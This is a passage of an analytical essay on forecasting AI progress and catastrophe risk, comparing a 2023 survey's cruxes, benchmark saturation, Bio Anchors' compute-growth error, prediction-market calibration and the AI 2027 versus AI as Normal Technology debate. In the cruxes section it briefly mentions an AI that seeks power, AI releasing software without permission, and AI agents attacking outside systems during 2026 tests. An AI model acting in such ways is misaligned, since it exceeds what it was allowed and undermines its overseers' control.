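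The table gives the median forecasts of catastrophe that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded for yes and no answers to this question and five others.

| Question | Status | Worried group: yes / no | Skeptics: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Yes | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | Test due in 2030 | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
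| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | Runs to 2030 | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI writes and releases better AI software, unasked | Runs to 2030 | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Developer tries to disable a costly AI that sought power | Runs to 2030 | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| 15% of Americans call AI the top problem | Poll due in 2030 | 25% / 20.5% | 0.13% / 0.12% |

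Neither group had expected a mathematical breakthrough to change its forecast much. By their own figures, now that AI has solved such a problem, the worried group should be at about 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%, the same as their medians at the end of the study. If AI had not solved one by 2030, the figures would have been 23.8% and 0.10%. The gap between the groups in log odds is therefore 5.3, compared with 5.7 if AI had failed, so the breakthrough should leave nearly all of their disagreement in place.

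The worried group had also thought this outcome less likely than the skeptics did, with a median of 10% compared with 20%, so the result favors the skeptics' judgment by two to one. The forecasting question will probably favor the worried group. Alexander reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though the written criteria call for a test on 100 standard questions in 2030. The worried group had given AI a 33% chance of winning, and the skeptics had given it 19%. An AI win would therefore favor the worried group by 1.7 to one, and the two results together would barely change how much an onlooker trusts one group over the other.

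A win on the forecasting test should also double the median skeptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, from 0.10% to 0.20%, but a change that small is hard to detect in a survey of eleven people.

Other cruxes concern things that have partly happened, and whether those events count depends on the exact wording of the question. AI now does much of the programming at leading AI companies, but one question requires an AI to write software without being asked and release it without permission. AI agents also attacked outside computer systems during tests in 2026. Hacking counts toward the question about disabling an AI only if the developer then tries to disable or destroy the AI, and the AI must have cost at least $10 million to develop. An attack also would not settle the study's best convergent crux, which requires evaluators to find all three abilities it names.

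At least one crux looks very unlikely to come true. Both camps gave a 5% chance that 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a poll at the start of 2030. At the end of 2025, well under 1% named computers or technology of any kind.

The study's published forecasts stop in May 2023, so they cannot show whether anyone has updated on the mathematics result. A second survey could be informative even before the remaining questions resolve. If the participants correctly predicted how they would react to such a result, the proofs should hardly have changed their forecasts. A large rise in either camp would mean that they had underestimated how much a mathematical breakthrough would affect them, or that something else since 2023 had changed their minds. They had also imagined a solution at any time before 2030, so one that came three years early may have been stronger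 evidence about the speed of progress than they had allowed for. To distinguish these explanations, the survey would need to ask for reasons as well as forecasts.

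## Why lessons from other fields transfer poorly to AI timelines

The mathematical proofs of 2026 showed that forecasters had been wrong about when AI would reach a milestone. The proofs were much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Near-term evidence affects these two questions very differently, but people often merge them.

### When AI arrives and what it then does

A forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the product of two probabilities:

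P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes able enough) × P(catastrophe | it does)

Near-term results mostly change the first factor. If "able enough" means surpassing people at nearly all cognitive work, that factor was already close to 1 in both camps in the 2023 study of AI risk, at 90% for the median skeptic and 88% for the median worried participant. If both camps became certain that such AI was coming, the skeptics' forecast would rise from 0.12% to 0.13% (0.12/0.90) and the worried group's from 20% to 22.7% (20/0.88). The gap in log odds would go from 5.3 to 5.4.

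This is a simplification, because when AI reaches that level may matter as well as whether it does. If it did so in 2030, people would have less time to prepare, and there would be seventy years left in the century for something to go wrong. The skeptics might then raise their second factor too. But they would do so because of an argument about what powerful AI does, which can't be derived from a benchmark score.

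Disagreements about arrival dates are easier to settle. If one person expects AGI in 2030 and another expects it in 2060, the next ten years will be informative whether or not AGI arrives. Comparisons with other fields are therefore most useful for dates, but several features of AI make them less useful than they seem.

### Yardsticks that wear out

Climate scientists argued for forty years about a quantity measured in degrees, a unit whose meaning stayed the same throughout. Researchers measure AI mainly with benchmarks, which stop being useful once AI systems answer nearly everything correctly. When the best model already scores 97% on a test, two forecasters cannot disagree by more than a few points about future scores, so their forecasts converge automatically. Then researchers introduce a harder test, scores start low again, and the forecasts diverge again.

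People with very different views of AI expect benchmark scores to keep rising. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* expects much slower change than the scenario *AI 2027*, but in 2025 the two sides wrote a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It says AI systems may outscore the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The two sides disagree about what that would mean. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think the tests poorly represent the jobs they are supposed to stand for. The *AI 2027* side agrees that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller.

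Combining many tests into one index helps somewhat. The AI Futures Project now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says is growing by 15 points a year. But the group does not fully trust the index either. The index implied that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones. That would have meant China already had a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which seemed false to the forecasters, so they suspected the real gap was larger.

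Forecasters can also revise their estimates of the past. *AI 2027* predicted how much AI would speed up AI software research. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of this speedup for early 2025 so much that its new figures for the end of that year resembled its old figures for the start (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Part of the shortfall against the scenario therefore comes from the revised baseline rather than from slow progress since.

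AGI has no fixed definition. The joint article defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor add that strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, so a laboratory could not build it without a long period of real-world feedback. By that standard, two people could test the same model, get the same results, and disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Organizers of forecasting surveys have had to rely on people's judgments, such as Nick Bostrom's in the XPT and the panel's own in LEAP.

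Some measures of AI, such as revenue and solved mathematical problems, keep their meaning over time. Forecasters could agree on a long record of such results, but they would still have to decide how much revenue or how many theorems correspond to AGI, the question on which they differ most.

### Choosing which trend to extend

In the XPT and in Tetlock's long-range studies, a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat over a few years, because borders and nuclear arsenals mostly stay as they are. The same forecast does badly for anything that grows by a constant percentage. Suppose a quantity goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in successive years. If the doubling continues, it will reach 32 three years later. A "no change" forecast would be 4, and a forecast that adds the latest annual gain of 2 each year would be 10.

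Most AI forecasters know this and extend percentage growth instead, but they can still get the rate wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Biological Anchors, a widely read forecast that compared the computation available for training AI with the amount AGI might need, using the human brain as one guide. Her central date for AGI was in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that her framework held up well but her date was about twenty years too late.

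The error was in the growth of "effective compute," the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently researchers use it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update, put its growth at about 3.6-fold a year, but it was actually 10.7-fold. Crossing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 years at the higher one.

Most of that difference came from a single input, the speed at which better algorithms reduce the computation a task requires. Cotra relied mainly on a study of an image-recognition task, in which the requirement halved every 16 months. She guessed that progress toward AGI would be slower and used about 30% a year, or a halving every 32 months. The true rate turned out to be about 200% a year, or a halving every seven and a half months. She wrote in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. When John Crox put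 newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

This happened mostly because forecasters failed to measure a steady trend, not because the trend suddenly sped up. The retrospective counts only two real breaks in the history of AI trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. So the usual claim that trend extrapolation fails for AI progress is too strong. Extrapolation has worked when forecasters picked the right quantity and the right rate, but an error in the rate compounds every year, and that error grows much less in slow-moving fields.

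How fast AI's speedup of coding is growing is still in dispute. Anthropic's surveys of its own employees put the speedup at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. Taken literally, these figures mean that the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* adjusts for an unusually strong new model and gets a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower, which gave him a wait of 21 months for an automated coder. The two shorter doubling times would cut that wait to about 8 or 15 months, though all three estimates start from the same surveys.

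### Biases with opposite signs

If forecasters in every field erred in the same direction, people could correct forecasts about AI with lessons from other fields. In October 2026, a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published the largest test so far of whether they do in PNAS. The team examined about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, covers twelve subject areas and forecast horizons from hours to years.

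The crowds did very well overall. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, summarizes the result by saying that events with a forecast of *p*% happen about *p*% of the time. This is called calibration, and it is a property of a large set of forecasts. One dry day does not refute a 70% forecast of rain, but if it rains on only half of the days with that forecast, the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

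According to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a NEWSru.co.il news report on the study, the crowds departed from the overall pattern on some subjects. They gave probabilities that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for election-related events. They were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, and their later gains in accuracy came mainly from getting better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

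The result for technology seems to conflict with the record on AI. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. Both findings can be true because AI capabilities are only one part of technology. The XPT had the same split on a small scale. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants expected too little of AI and too much of climate technology. An analyst who lowered every technology forecast to correct for the average bias would have improved the hydrogen forecasts and worsened the AI benchmark forecasts.

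A crowd's calibration is also little evidence that its members agree. If half of a crowd says 10%, the other half says 90%, and such events happen half the time, the crowd's average of 50% is perfectly calibrated even though its members disagree sharply. The study also can't show that forecasts of AGI or extinction are reliable, because researchers can check forecasts against the results of a thousand election questions, but AGI will arrive only once.

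### Forecasts that change their own subject

A prediction that AGI is near may attract investment that brings it nearer, and a prediction of disaster may persuade governments to slow development. Either effect would weaken the link between how good a forecast was and whether it came true.

The effect of investment on dates is probably modest. Suppose that the arrival of AGI depends only on effective compute, which keeps growing 10.7-fold a year. A forecast persuasive enough to double all spending on AI, once, would bring the date forward by

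ln 2 / ln 10.7 = 0.29 years

or about three and a half months. Even a tenfold increase in spending would save only about a year. That is small beside disagreements of ten or thirty years. Regulation could matter much more, because a ban or a cap on computing power would delay the date for as long as it stayed in force.

The AI Futures Project's documentation once implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns in AI development, while some of its forecasters assumed they did not. The project now excludes slowdowns from its forecasts by assuming the fastest feasible development.

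That is a reasonable solution, and other fields use it. The surveys on sea level asked for forecasts under a given amount of warming, so that ice experts did not have to predict climate policy. But anyone can look up how much the planet has warmed, whereas it will be hard to say whether AI development went as fast as it could have. If 2035 arrives without AI that can replace the programmers at a leading company, after a decade of mild regulation and nervous investors, some people will conclude that the short timelines were wrong, and others that nobody tested them.

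### Two camps and one year of evidence

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in April 2025, are probably the best-known statements of the fast and slow views. In July 2025, people from both camps attended a two-day workshop and tried to find near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted the joint article from his conversations with both sides. The table shows their positions as of 2025.

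| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle to rapid change | AI's own abilities, until it can automate AI research | Slow adoption and the need for real-world feedback |
| Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| If AI automates AI research | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks limit progress |
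| If strong AGI is in use within ten years | The world changes radically | The "normal technology" view has failed |

The last row shows how these camps differ from the groups in the 2023 study. The camps agree that strong AGI in the next decade would have extraordinary effects, so much of their dispute is about when it will arrive, which evidence can settle. But their predictions stay close together until late in the development of AGI. Both sides expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, some other part will limit the process, and overall progress will speed up only moderately. A reader of the article asked about a 2027 in which AI handles 60–70% of research tasks while people still supply the original ideas, which would be consistent with both sides' views.

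They also made some of the same predictions about what AI would fail to do. None of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both camps were therefore wrong by more than two years, unless mathematics does not count as science or the systems had more human help than "independently" allows. Because both camps made this error, it gives readers little reason to believe one over the other.

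The results also fit either account afterward. In the *AI 2027* account, AI that can produce major proofs should soon be able to do AI research. In the *AI as Normal Technology* account, mathematics is close to a best case for AI, since a system can check a proof without waiting for feedback from customers, patients or courts.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains numbers and dates, but its grades still leave room for interpretation. The AI Futures Project scored 15 quantitative predictions for 2025 and, averaging them by category, estimated progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. The average of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the group had meant to publish and 0.66 times the pace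 of the one it had published by mistake.

Its markers for the end of 2026 also give conflicting evidence. The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year, which Anthropic had passed by September. One version of the accompanying model had AI completing three-week coding tasks with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, so the task length would have had to double about every six weeks to reach three working weeks (about 120 hours) by December.

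In August Kokotajlo concluded that events were roughly on track but slower. The group thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation," had held up very well, but considered the next section, in which China consolidates its AI projects, more of a miss. Its largest numerical error was on public attention to AI. The group wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed far more prominent than a year before even though the poll had not moved. That may well be right, but Tetlock's experts gave the same sort of explanation for their failed forecasts and seldom for their successful ones.

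Narayanan and Kapoor gave fewer dates, which makes it harder to show that they were wrong, but they did name some developments that would count against their view. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. In a discussion titled *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter says Narayanan told an interviewer he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period ends this month, but nobody wrote down criteria for working out of the box, so people can disagree about whether any assistant now on sale qualifies. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor planned to finish a book on their framework in late 2026 and publish it in 2027, so their fullest account of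 the year is probably still to come.

The joint article ends with a plan to develop measurements that would tell the two futures apart early. These would be more valuable than another year of benchmark scores, but a measurement is useful only if the camps already disagree about what it will show. Two days of searching in 2025 found no such measurement.

### The case for AI as a fast-learning field

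AI forecasters are still in a much better position than forecasters of nuclear war. A single scenario produced 15 gradable numbers in its first nine months, while a quiet year in nuclear affairs produces one very weak piece of evidence. The 15 numbers overlap, so they count as fewer independent results, but even three or four of those a year would be a great improvement.

Forecasts of short timelines can also be tested sooner. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance that AI able to replace a leading company's programmers will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A skeptic might give 5% and 10%. If such AI exists by January 2030, an onlooker should shift her odds toward the first forecaster by a factor of 12 (0.60/0.05). If it still does not exist in January 2035, she should shift them toward the skeptic by a factor of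 4.5 (0.90/0.20). If two experts instead put the annual risk of a nuclear attack at 1% and 0.1%, it would take about 166 years without an attack to shift the odds by a factor of 4.5.

A missed deadline should also change the forecast of anyone who believed in it, although it may leave them less certain. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving from 2027 through 2029 and spreads the other 25% evenly over the next twenty years. Her median is the start of 2029, and the middle half of her distribution runs from 2028 to 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, her median jumps to 2040 and the middle half runs from 2035 to 2045. Her forecast is now much closer to that of someone who expects AGI in the 2050s, but its middle half is five times as wide. When asked whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average,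 but that the uncertainty could easily grow if timelines turned out to be longer.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a deadline only weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a version of that prediction precise enough to be proved true or false, and gives it about a 6% chance. An onlooker who had equally trusted Redwood and a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance should favor Redwood by nearly two to one if the prediction fails, and the other forecaster by more than eight to one if it comes true.
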